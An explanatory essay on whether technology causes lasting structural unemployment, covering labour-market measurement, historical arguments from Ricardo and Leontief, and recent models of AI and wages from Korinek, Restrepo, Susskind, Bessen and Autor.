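# Technological Unemployment as a Structural Problem: Evidence and Disputes since Frey and Osborne's 2013 Estimate

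## What technological unemployment means and how it differs from a slump

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Unemployment had stayed high across the rich countries since the 2008 financial crisis, and the estimate revived the old question of whether technology can put people out of work in a way that an economic recovery does not reverse.

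In 1931, a US government committee on technological unemployment wrote that machines undoubtedly put workers out of work, and that the real dispute was whether they raised or lowered total employment over a period of years. The economist Peter Diamond quotes the passage in *Cyclical Unemployment, Structural Unemployment* (2013) and remarks that predictions of a new, permanently higher level of unemployment have repeatedly proved wrong.

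Most of the later literature uses the definition John Maynard Keynes gave in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he described technological unemployment as the result of labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, it can occur even when there is still work to be done, as long as employers learn to do without people faster than anyone finds other things for those people to do. Keynes pointed to US factory output per head, which had risen 40 percent between 1919 and 1925, and he thought that within his readers' lifetimes farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took.

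Both sides of the present dispute over technological unemployment can fairly quote Keynes. Frey and Osborne cite his definition as a prediction that such unemployment would become widespread, but in the next sentence of his essay Keynes calls it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". The essay looks a hundred years ahead, so "temporary" could mean a long time, and Keynes did not expect everyone to return to full-time work. He expected living standards to rise four- to eightfold and people to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

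### Frictional, cyclical and structural unemployment

Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) dealt with the unemployment that slumps cause. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes's 1930 essay had already distinguished technological unemployment from such temporary breakdowns. Economists now usually sort unemployment into three types by cause. Frictional unemployment is the short gap while someone looks for a new job, and some always exists because people keep changing employers. Cyclical unemployment comes from a temporary shortfall of spending. Firms lay people off or stop hiring in a recession, and the jobs come back in the recovery.

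Structural unemployment persists even when demand in the economy is normal. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2025) describes it as a mismatch between workers and the available jobs, and lists technology as one possible cause alongside trade and changing consumer tastes. The argument about automation requires a slightly wider definition that also covers people who are out of work because demand for their labour has gone.

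Technological unemployment is not always structural. A copy typist who loses her job to a word processor and finds other office work two months later was frictionally unemployed. The contested claim is that machines can leave large numbers of people without work for much longer, in booms as well as slumps.

If that happened, it should show up in the natural, or noncyclical, rate of unemployment, which is the frictional and structural unemployment that remains when cyclical unemployment is zero. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about 4.3 percent for the United States in early 2025. Lasting technological unemployment would be a rise in this rate that demography and other causes could not explain.

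### Waiting for the recovery

The simplest way to tell a structural problem from a slump is to wait and see whether unemployment falls back to its old level once spending recovers. If it does, the rise was cyclical.

This takes years, and the answer can still mislead because slumps also do lasting damage. In *The Natural Beveridge Curve*, Anderson and Lubik (2026) estimated the natural rate for the United States back to 1959. It barely moved in the mild recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, but it rose after the much deeper ones that began in 2007 and 2020. So unemployment that outlasts a recession may be caused by the recession itself rather than by machines.

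### Job loss, job finding and the length of unemployment

How long people stay unemployed is another clue, and some simple arithmetic connects it to the unemployment rate. Macmillan's *Job Loss, Job Finding, and the Natural Rate of Unemployment*, a textbook chapter, sets it out as follows. Let the labour force L be fixed, with E people employed and U unemployed. Each month a share s of the employed lose or leave their jobs, and a share f of the unemployed find one. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, that is, when fU = sE. Replacing E with L − U and dividing by L gives the steady-state unemployment rate u = U/L:

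$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

Suppose s is 1.5 percent and f is 28.5 percent. Then u is 1.5/30, or 5 percent. If f drops to 20 percent and s stays the same, u rises to 1.5/21.5, or about 7 percent, with no extra layoffs.

The average spell of unemployment lasts 1/f months, as Mukoyama and Şahin show in *Frictional labor markets*, so in this example it lengthens from three and a half months to five. The unemployment rate also adjusts quickly, with about three quarters of the rise arriving within six months, because the gap between the actual rate and its new steady state is multiplied each month by 1 − s − f, here 0.785.

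A new technology could increase unemployment by raising the separation rate, s, or lowering the job-finding rate, f. Layoffs raise s and tend to get noticed. When a firm buys software and doesn't advertise the posts it would otherwise have filled, s does not change, and the effect appears only as a lower f.

The unemployment rate alone can't distinguish these cases. In one of Mukoyama and Şahin's examples, monthly values of 3.4 percent for s and 45 percent for f also produce a rate of 7.0 percent, but the average spell lasts a little over two months. People in that example lose jobs often and find new ones fast. The same rate can also result when fewer people lose their jobs but those who do stay unemployed for a long time.

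Long spells of unemployment during a recession are weak evidence of a structural problem, because job finding falls in every ordinary downturn too. Shimer (2012), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, attributed three quarters of the fluctuations in US unemployment since 1948 to the job-finding probability and a quarter to people leaving employment. A job-finding rate that stays low after employers have started advertising again would be stronger evidence, but identifying this pattern requires data on vacancies.

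### The Beveridge curve

The Beveridge curve plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate over time, and it slopes roughly downward. Booms sit at the top left, with many vacancies and few unemployed people, and slumps at the bottom right. A fall in spending moves the economy down the curve. When the unemployed increasingly lack the skills that firms want, vacancies and unemployment are both high, and the curve itself shifts outward. *Assessing Maximum Employment* (Foote, Fujita and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the Federal Reserve's review of its monetary policy strategy, sets out this usual reading.

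Diamond describes how economists use the two movements to split a rise in unemployment into structural and cyclical parts. They pick a full-employment point on the old curve and another on the new one. In a hypothetical case where these points are at 5 and 6 percent unemployment and actual unemployment rises from 5 to 9 percent, they count one percentage point of the rise as structural and the other three as cyclical, which stimulus could potentially cure.

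However, the curve can appear to shift for cyclical reasons. Firms post vacancies quickly when demand picks up but take time to fill them, so a recovery traces a loop above the old curve. In a depressed market, firms may also recruit less actively and workers may search less hard, which raises unemployment at any given level of vacancies. Foote and colleagues conclude that plotting unemployment against vacancies is generally not enough to separate cyclical from structural shocks. Diamond and Ayşegül Şahin assembled data back to 1951 and found several outward shifts. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), none of them indicated a rise in structural unemployment.

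The Beveridge curve can also miss technological unemployment. An outward shift is a sign of mismatch, but if machines gave firms less reason to hire, vacancies would fall as unemployment rose, and the economy would move down the existing curve just as it does in a slump. In the standard model in Mukoyama and Şahin's chapter, a permanent fall in the output of a worker–firm pair leads to fewer vacancies and higher unemployment on an unchanged curve. A stable Beveridge curve is therefore decent evidence against growing mismatch but hardly any evidence against a lasting loss of demand for labour. Detecting that loss would require waiting to see whether vacancies recover when spending does.

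### People who stop looking

US statisticians count someone as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the previous four weeks. Anyone who gives up looking leaves the labour force, and the unemployment rate falls.

Take 1,000 adults, of whom 589 work and 31 are looking for work. The labour force is 620 and the unemployment rate is 5 percent. If ten of the 31 stop looking, the rate falls to 3.4 percent (21 out of 610), although not one more person has a job. Two other ratios guard against this: the participation rate, which is the labour force as a share of the adult population, and the employment-to-population ratio, which is what it sounds like. They fit together in a simple identity:

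$$\text{employment-to-population} = (1-u) \times \text{participation}$$

In the example participation drops from 62 to 61 percent, while employment-to-population stays at 58.9 percent throughout.

Something similar happened in the United States in November 2026, when employers shed 6,000 jobs but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Participation slipped to 61.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026), and the employment-to-population ratio was 59.3 percent (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

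A shrinking labour force alone does not show that machines are replacing workers. Net immigration was close to zero in 2026, and Foote and colleagues attribute most of the fall in US participation over the past 25 years to baby boomers reaching retirement age. Looking only at people aged 25 to 54 removes most of this effect.

### From a task a machine can do to a fall in employment

Arguments about automation often slide between four claims:

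- A task is automatable: a machine could do it.
- A job is automated: an employer has actually handed it to a machine.
- A worker is displaced: someone has lost a post as a result.
- Total employment falls: the economy as a whole has fewer people in work.

The history of bank tellers shows that automating a central task of a job does not necessarily reduce employment in that job. In the 1970s and 1980s, US banks installed cash machines, which took over a task that had been central to the teller's work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), the number of branches then grew, tellers moved on to explaining financial services, and overall teller employment rose. It has declined more recently as banking has moved online. A correct prediction in 1970 that machines would dispense cash would have been very little help in predicting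 the number of tellers in 1990.

One step need not lead to the next. A machine that could do the job may cost more than the people who do it now, or regulators may not allow it. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent refers only to what machines could do, and they say they do not estimate how many jobs employers will automate. An employer who does automate a job may move the worker to another job in the firm, or wait for a retirement, so that the loss falls on whoever would have been hired next. Displaced workers may find other jobs, or the savings from automation may pay for hiring elsewhere.

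Even if new jobs replace the old ones, the people who lose the old jobs are not necessarily the people who get the new ones, which may be in another industry or another part of the country, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Total employment can grow while displaced workers suffer long-term losses of income and even of health. In a growing population, employment and unemployment can also rise together. A record number of jobs therefore does not refute a claim of technological unemployment, and what happens to displaced workers has to be measured separately.

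### Occupations, jobs and tasks

An occupation is a category of work, such as bank teller. A job is one person's post within it, and a task is one activity done in that post. Two tellers at different branches have the same occupation but may do quite different tasks, which matters a good deal when researchers estimate how many jobs are at risk.

The two main sources of data treat this variation differently. O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, has one profile per occupation, with descriptions of its tasks and scores for the abilities they require. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations and drew on information from labour market analysts and surveys of workers and experts. PIAAC, the adult skills survey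 of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), records what individual workers say they do at work, so two people in the same occupation can give different answers. Neither source directly measures whether a machine could do the work, so researchers have to infer that from the descriptions.

For a decade before 2013, the inference usually rested on a distinction that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane drew in 2003. As Frey and Osborne summarise it, a routine task follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down, while people do not understand a non-routine task well enough to specify it in code. Both kinds of task can be manual or cognitive. Repetitive assembly is routine manual work and bookkeeping is largely routine cognitive work, whereas driving a truck and persuading a customer are both non-routine. Until then, computers had mostly replaced people in routine tasks,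 both manual and cognitive.

The boundary between what computers can and cannot do has moved since 2003, when Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne judged that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, goes further because it learns from examples of people's work without needing explicit rules. The Congressional Research Service lists writing, medical diagnosis and reviewing job applications among the tasks people now use it for. The 2003 distinction still describes well what computers had done to work by then, but the fact that a task is non-routine no longer means it is safe from automation.

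## The case that technology can cause lasting unemployment

Even if every kind of task could in principle be automated, lasting unemployment would not necessarily follow. The case for it needs four premises: machines take over tasks that people used to do, the set of tasks in which people keep an advantage shrinks, people who lose work cannot retrain or move fast enough to reach the remaining tasks, and wages do not fall far enough for employers to hire everyone anyway. The last premise is the hardest to defend, because in a textbook labour market anyone who accepts a low enough wage finds a job.

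### Ricardo on machinery

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines did workers no lasting harm. He reasoned that if a new machine put stocking makers out of work, the capital once spent on their wages would be used to employ somebody to make something else, since demand for goods other than food has no obvious limit. He withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Economists from William Whewell in 1831 to Paul Samuelson in 1994 have argued over the chapter, as Freni and Salvadori (2019) note in *Ricardo on machinery*.

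Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which he pays out as wages. Each year his workers produce £15,000 worth of new necessities, and he consumes £2,000 of this as profit and starts again. Then one year he has half the workers build a machine.

| | Before | Year the machine is built | After |
|---|---|---|---|
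| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of new machine | – | £7,500 | – |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner still has £20,000 of capital and makes £2,000 a year, so he has no reason to avoid the change. But more of his capital is now in machinery, and the fund for wages has fallen by 58 percent. Employment depends on what Ricardo calls the gross produce, but the owner cares only about the net produce.

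Ricardo's example shows that machinery can reduce the demand for labour, but it assumes a sudden invention that diverts capital already used to pay wages. Ricardo says that real inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let owners save more, and these savings to restore the demand for labour before long. But he thought a growing share of new capital would go into machines, so demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital.

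### Leontief's horses and the shrinking set of tasks

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubted that new investment would keep providing jobs for displaced workers. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, estimated that creating one job might have taken $10,000 of investment twenty years earlier, took $20,000 when he wrote, and would easily take $50,000 twenty years later. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift. This evidence is suggestive at best, because more capital per worker has also made workers more productive and raised their pay.

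Leontief's best-known comparison is with horses. If a farm's harvest stays constant while tractors replace nine of its ten horses, the harvest per horse rises tenfold even though the farm needs horses less. So rising output per worker does not show that employers need workers more. His other example is long-distance telephone calls. A million calls once took several thousand switchboard operators but only a few dozen by 1979, and productivity, measured as calls per operator, would become infinite once the last operator left.

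In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had. Horses had little else to do once tractors arrived, whereas people who left farms went to factories and offices. The comparison therefore works only if machines also take over the jobs to which people would move. Leontief thought computers would do this. In a 1982 passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that earlier machines had displaced muscle but computers were taking on mental work, first simple and then increasingly complex.

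Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, has developed this second premise furthest, in his book *A World Without Work* (2020) and in later lectures. In the lecture *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) says that new technology substitutes for people in some tasks and complements them in others, by raising demand for work that machines can't yet do. He accepts that past generations who feared machines usually underestimated the complementing effect. But he argues that this effect weakens as machines take on more tasks, because extra spending creates work for people only if they are still the better choice for providing whatever the money buys. The argument doesn't rely on there being a fixed amount of work in the economy, an error critics often find in such arguments and call the "lump of labour" fallacy. It does rely on machines continuing to take on more tasks, and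 Open Letters Review's *A World Without Work by Daniel Susskind* criticizes the book for taking a great deal for granted on this point.

The obvious objection is that two centuries of automation have not produced this result. Some arithmetic in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows why the past may be a poor guide. Suppose a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. Let β be the share of all tasks that machines do, and p<sub>τ</sub> the share of jobs with τ core tasks. If automation strikes tasks independently, the share of jobs that people still fill is

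$$1-\sum_{\tau} p_\tau\,\beta^{\tau}$$

If every job has ten core tasks, each task is automated independently of the others, and a job disappears only when all ten are automated, then automating half of all tasks eliminates only 0.1 percent of jobs. Automating 90 percent eliminates 35 percent of jobs, and automating 99 percent eliminates 90 percent. Most job losses come late, so a long period with few losses is weak evidence that they won't come. But the tasks within a job tend to resemble one another, so the independence assumption is doubtful, and employers can cut staff well before machines can do an entire job.

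Whether people run out of tasks depends on how complex human work can get. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines take over more complex ones over time. If automation is slow enough, people always have work, and wages may rise forever. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines can eventually do everything people can. In one simulation that Korinek presents in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then plummet. That percentage depends on the parameters he chose.

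### Retraining and moving

The third premise is about speed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, made it the centre of *Race Against the Machine* (2011), which they wrote while US unemployment was still high after the financial crisis. They argued that computing power grows exponentially while skills, firms and institutions change slowly, so workers fall further behind even if suitable jobs exist. They also allowed that a worker may stay unemployed indefinitely if neither the worker nor any entrepreneur can think of a profitable use for his or her skills.

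Susskind (2026), in the lecture *Work, Out of Reach*, gives three reasons why people may not take the jobs that exist. They may lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or refuse work that conflicts with their idea of who they are. He considers the last reason the least explored and perhaps the most important. He calls the result "frictional technological unemployment", but because it can last for years, it would usually be called structural. In his book, he cites working-age American men, one in six of whom were out of work. This is evidence that many people can be without a job in a growing economy, but it does not establish that technology is the cause.

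Korinek has since quantified the speed problem with four co-authors at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides US workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else. In the model, AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, who then look for other jobs, but a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, even though wages in the other occupations are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI.

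Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The model probably understates the harm of any given amount of displacement, because workers who switch occupations earn the new group's full wage immediately and lost incomes never cause a slump in spending. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which could eliminate the jobs that displaced workers move into.

### Why wages may not fall far enough

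Anyone who expects machines to leave people jobless has to explain why those people wouldn't work for less. Korinek, whom the Carnegie Endowment places among "the alarmed" in the debate over AI and jobs, raises this objection himself. He says in his lecture that employers will hire people as long as those people will work at any wage. He therefore expects wages to fall beyond the very short term, while the number of jobs stays about the same.

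The reply is that wages usually have a floor below which they can't or won't fall. Suppose a machine can sort as many parcels for $6 as a person sorts in an hour. No employer will then pay a person more than $6 an hour to sort them. If a sorter's floor is $10, the firm uses the machine, and she is out of work unless she can do another job that pays at least $10. The floor did her no harm when the machine cost $12, because the firm could pay her $11 and still save a dollar. A floor that has been harmless for years can therefore start to cause unemployment when machines get cheaper, even if neither the law nor what workers want has changed.

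Several things could set the floor at $10:

- **A minimum wage or a union agreement.** She may be willing to work for $6, but the firm may not offer it. She keeps looking, so statisticians count her as unemployed.
- **Benefits and other income.** Economists call the lowest wage a person will accept the reservation wage. If she would lose $7 in benefits for each hour she worked and spend $3 on travel and childcare, a $6 job would leave her $4 an hour worse off than staying at home. She may stop looking, and the unemployment rate then misses her.
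- **Subsistence.** If food and rent cost the equivalent of $10 for each hour she can work, she can't live on $6, however willing she is. Korinek's slides *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* warn that the competitive wage may fall below this level.
- **The employer's own interest.** If a cut from $10 to $6 made her work half as fast, an hour's worth of sorting would cost the firm $12. Theories of this sort are called efficiency-wage theories. In the version that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984, firms pay above the market rate so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking.

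Some of these wage floors fall when unemployment rises. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that in Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory the wage needed to prevent slacking falls as unemployment rises. It also cites David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald, who found in more than a dozen countries that wages are lower where unemployment is higher. Lower wages make automation less profitable, so some displaced workers find work again.

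Leontief thought that a wage cut would only delay job losses. If the sorter accepts $5.50, she keeps her job until the machine costs $5. He expected a drastic general wage cut to slow the adoption of machines for a while, after which the old trend would resume. Ricardo had already noticed that employers often can't profitably use a machine until wages rise.

Governments can also change the outcome. If a minimum wage is the only obstacle, abolishing it puts the sorter back to work at $6. Or the state could pay her a $4 subsidy on top of the firm's $6. The subsidy would have to grow as the machine got cheaper, but someone has to support her in any case. So unless wages fall below subsistence, policy largely determines how much of the damage appears as unemployment and how much as low pay.

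### Work for everyone at falling pay

If there is no floor, displaced workers stay employed and earn less. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek writes output after AGI as

$$Y = A\,F(K,\;L+M)$$

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is the work done by computers and robots. Adding M to L means that an employer can replace one with the other. Suppose, for illustration, that F is K<sup>1/3</sup>(L+M)<sup>2/3</sup>. The wage is then proportional to the cube root of K/(L+M). If machines multiply the total supply of labour by eight while capital and technology stay the same, the wage halves, say from $18 to $9. If capital also grows eightfold, the wage returns to $18. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. A drop to $9 with no floor leaves the unemployment rate unchanged,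 whereas a $10 floor would put people out of work.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, takes the argument to its limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute", and that compute grows without bound. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, while some supplementary work may stay with people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

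$$Y = A\left(Q+\sum_s C_s H_s\right)$$

Here Q is the stock of compute, H<sub>s</sub> is the number of people with skill s, C<sub>s</sub> is the compute needed to replace one of them, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. A worker with skill s earns A × C<sub>s</sub>. People have jobs because their work saves scarce compute, but the wage no longer rises as the economy grows. If replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of compute, labour receives half of all income when the economy has 100 units and 1 percent when it has 9,900, although nobody's pay has fallen.

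Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that output were worth more than their wages after AGI, moving them there would raise total output, but in an efficient economy no such move can. This weakens the wage-floor argument, because if average pay does not fall, most people's wages need not fall to the floor.

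The proof requires that people and compute be the only scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* assumes that production also needs an input that nobody can expand quickly. If that input is land, AI-run businesses could bid it away from the workers' zone. Restrepo accepts that the proof would then fail, but he thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even where the proof holds, it shows only that workers' total pay would not fall. If better algorithms automate the last task that a particular skill was good for, the wage for that skill drops at once, and anyone whose wage floor is above the new wage would be out of work.

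Other economists doubt that people would lose the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include physical tasks that stay expensive to automate. In the extended model, labour keeps a positive share of income however much compute grows. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the scarce input will be people who check the machines' work. Both replies in effect reject the second premise, since they leave people an advantage in some essential task.

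### A long transition or a permanent condition

In the transitional version of the case, there is enough work, but people take years or decades to reach it. In the permanent version, no task remains for which hiring a person is profitable. Ricardo's chapter mostly supports the transitional version, and so does most of *Race Against the Machine*. Susskind says the transitional version holds now and in the medium run, and that the permanent version is possible later but not inevitable.

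In Korinek's 2026 scenarios, wages typically end up higher once everyone has adjusted. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), which he wrote with Megan Juelfs, instead considers a future that ends in "the economic redundancy of labor", though even there the main mechanism is falling wages. In Restrepo's work, the decline in labour's share of income is also permanent, but people still have jobs.

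Leontief thought the decline in demand for labour would last, but he did not think mass unemployment had to follow. He wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. From 1870 to the mid-1940s, Americans absorbed much of the effect of labour-saving machines by working less, as the manufacturing week fell from 67 hours to 42. It then stopped falling and was still 41.8 hours in 1977. He wanted government to help shorten the week again and to support workers' incomes.

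Even AI of limited capability could cause lasting unemployment. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model AI that learns from workers and displaces them if they and their employers can't agree on new terms. With limited AI, the economy can settle into a steady state with more job creation but also higher unemployment. Using US data, Wang and Wong estimate that employment would fall by 23 percent, with half of the loss within five years. In their model, unlimited AI leads to growth and more employment. The result is sensitive to the parameters, and plausible values also produce endless cycles.

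## The case that displaced workers find other work

Economists who expect the labour market to absorb displaced workers mostly accept that machines take over tasks, but they dispute the premise that the set of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. In their view, technology changes which jobs exist far more than how many. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. The MIT economist Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that journalists and even experts overstate how far machines replace people because they overlook the ways automation raises demand for labour.

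Predictions of mass joblessness have a poor record. In 1935 Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. *Time* magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless" in 1961, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a commission on the problem, which concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, say that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale technological unemployment either. They explain that the machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities, and that factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries that economists had failed to foresee.

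This record mainly shows that people are bad at imagining future jobs. Early machines could not read, compute or make quick decisions, and Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. So the case depends on whether the mechanisms that created work in the past still do so.

### Lower prices and higher sales

When automation makes a product cheaper to produce, competition pushes its price down and people buy more of it. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when the extra sales are enough to save jobs. Let A be output per worker, w the wage and p the price. In a competitive industry whose only cost is labour, p = w/A. Employment is L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity people buy at price p.

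Suppose that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about e percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. If e and the wage stay constant, then

$$L=\frac{D(p)}{A}\;\propto\; A^{\,e-1}$$

If productivity doubles and the price halves, employment is multiplied by 2<sup>e−1</sup>, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Employment is unchanged at e = 1. At e = 0.5, sales rise to 1.41 times their old level, but each unit takes half the labour, so employment falls to 0.71 times its old level. At e = 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment rises to 1.41 times.

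Bessen estimated this elasticity for three American industries at the beginning and end of long periods:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, most people had few clothes, so as prices fell they bought more cloth and found new uses for it, such as curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Eventually people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts hardly increased sales. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

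Bessen calls his elasticities "very rough", and he generalizes from only three manufacturing industries. But his argument implies that faster AI development is not always worse for workers. It creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, but destroys them faster if demand is already close to saturated. The same product can go from one situation to the other, which is why Bessen limits his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years.

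### Income spent elsewhere

Even when an industry shrinks, its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. If the price of food halves and e, the price elasticity of demand, is 0.5, a household that spent $100 a week on food buys 41 percent more for $71 and has $29 left. In Bessen's simple industry, where all revenue goes to wages, farm wages also fall by $29. The household pays for as much labour as farming has released if it spends the $29 on something equally labour-intensive, and for less if it buys something that machines mostly produce.

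Autor's example is the car, which put stable hands and blacksmiths out of work but created a market for roadside motels and fast food. Richer households also buy more restaurant meals, haircuts and fitness classes, services that technology has not changed much.

This mechanism would fail if people ran out of things to want. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people choose to do that, so their wants have evidently grown with their incomes. But workers have also taken some of the gains as free time. Mokyr and colleagues cite figures showing that annual hours per employee in the most industrialized Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. There are still so many jobs partly because each one now involves far fewer hours of work.

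The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, thinks that people who forecast both very fast growth and mass unemployment have not explained what the extra output would be for. That is a fair question, but the owners of AI systems could spend their profits on more computing power or on goods that other machines make, and then little of the money would reach workers.

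### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Falling prices and rising incomes create demand for work that nobody was paying for before, so it is a fallacy to treat the amount of work in an economy as fixed.

Accusations of this fallacy are common in the debate about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI, made this accusation when it dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy". ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, makes the same accusation. It argues that savings from automation return to the economy as higher wages and profits and lower prices, and that people then spend the money on things like personal trainers.

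The charge is fair against anyone who adds up the jobs that machines could do and calls the total future unemployment, but it does not rebut Susskind's argument that machines may do the additional work too. If people save money on accountants and spend it on fitness training, human trainers benefit only as long as customers prefer them, at their prices, to a machine that does the same thing. Autor (2026) makes this point in a set of lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. In an economy where AI can do every task, there would be "plenty of work", but it would not matter whether people did any of it.

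So the reabsorption argument also depends on people keeping an advantage in enough of the new work at wages they can accept. ITIF claims they will, and cites police officers, plumbers, priests and other workers whom it does not expect AI to replace. But that is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and the lump-of-labour fallacy is irrelevant to whether it is right.

### The tasks that machines leave to people

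Automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable, which is one reason people might keep an advantage. Autor explains this with Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, production takes several steps, and failure at any one of them ruins the product.

Suppose making a product takes ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and the product works only if every step succeeds. It will work 35 percent of the time. If one worker improves her step to 99 percent, that figure rises by about 3.5 percentage points. If machines make the other nine steps perfect, the same improvement raises the success rate by 9 points, so her employer has more than twice as much reason to pay for her skill.

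Bank tellers illustrate both this mechanism and the effect of lower costs. After cash machines arrived, tellers moved from handling cash to selling financial services. Between 1988 and 2004, US banks cut the number of tellers at an average branch by over a third, but they also increased the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent. Teller employment rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Autor warns against treating this case as typical. Bank deregulation also encouraged the new branches, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce, and someone who could count cash but not sell loans was unlikely to do well.

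Radiology is the favourite recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that ten years later, US regulators had cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but hospitals were short of radiologists, which it attributes partly to an ageing population. It also quotes Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose book *Messy Jobs* (2026) argues that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. A radiologist reads scans, but also checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are and signs the report.

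Bessen found that complete automation of an occupation used to be very rare. By his count, only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But this count misses some of the jobs lost to technology. It leaves out telegraph operators because new technology made the telegraph obsolete without automating their work. An occupation can also lose most of its workers without disappearing, and the count doesn't include those losses.

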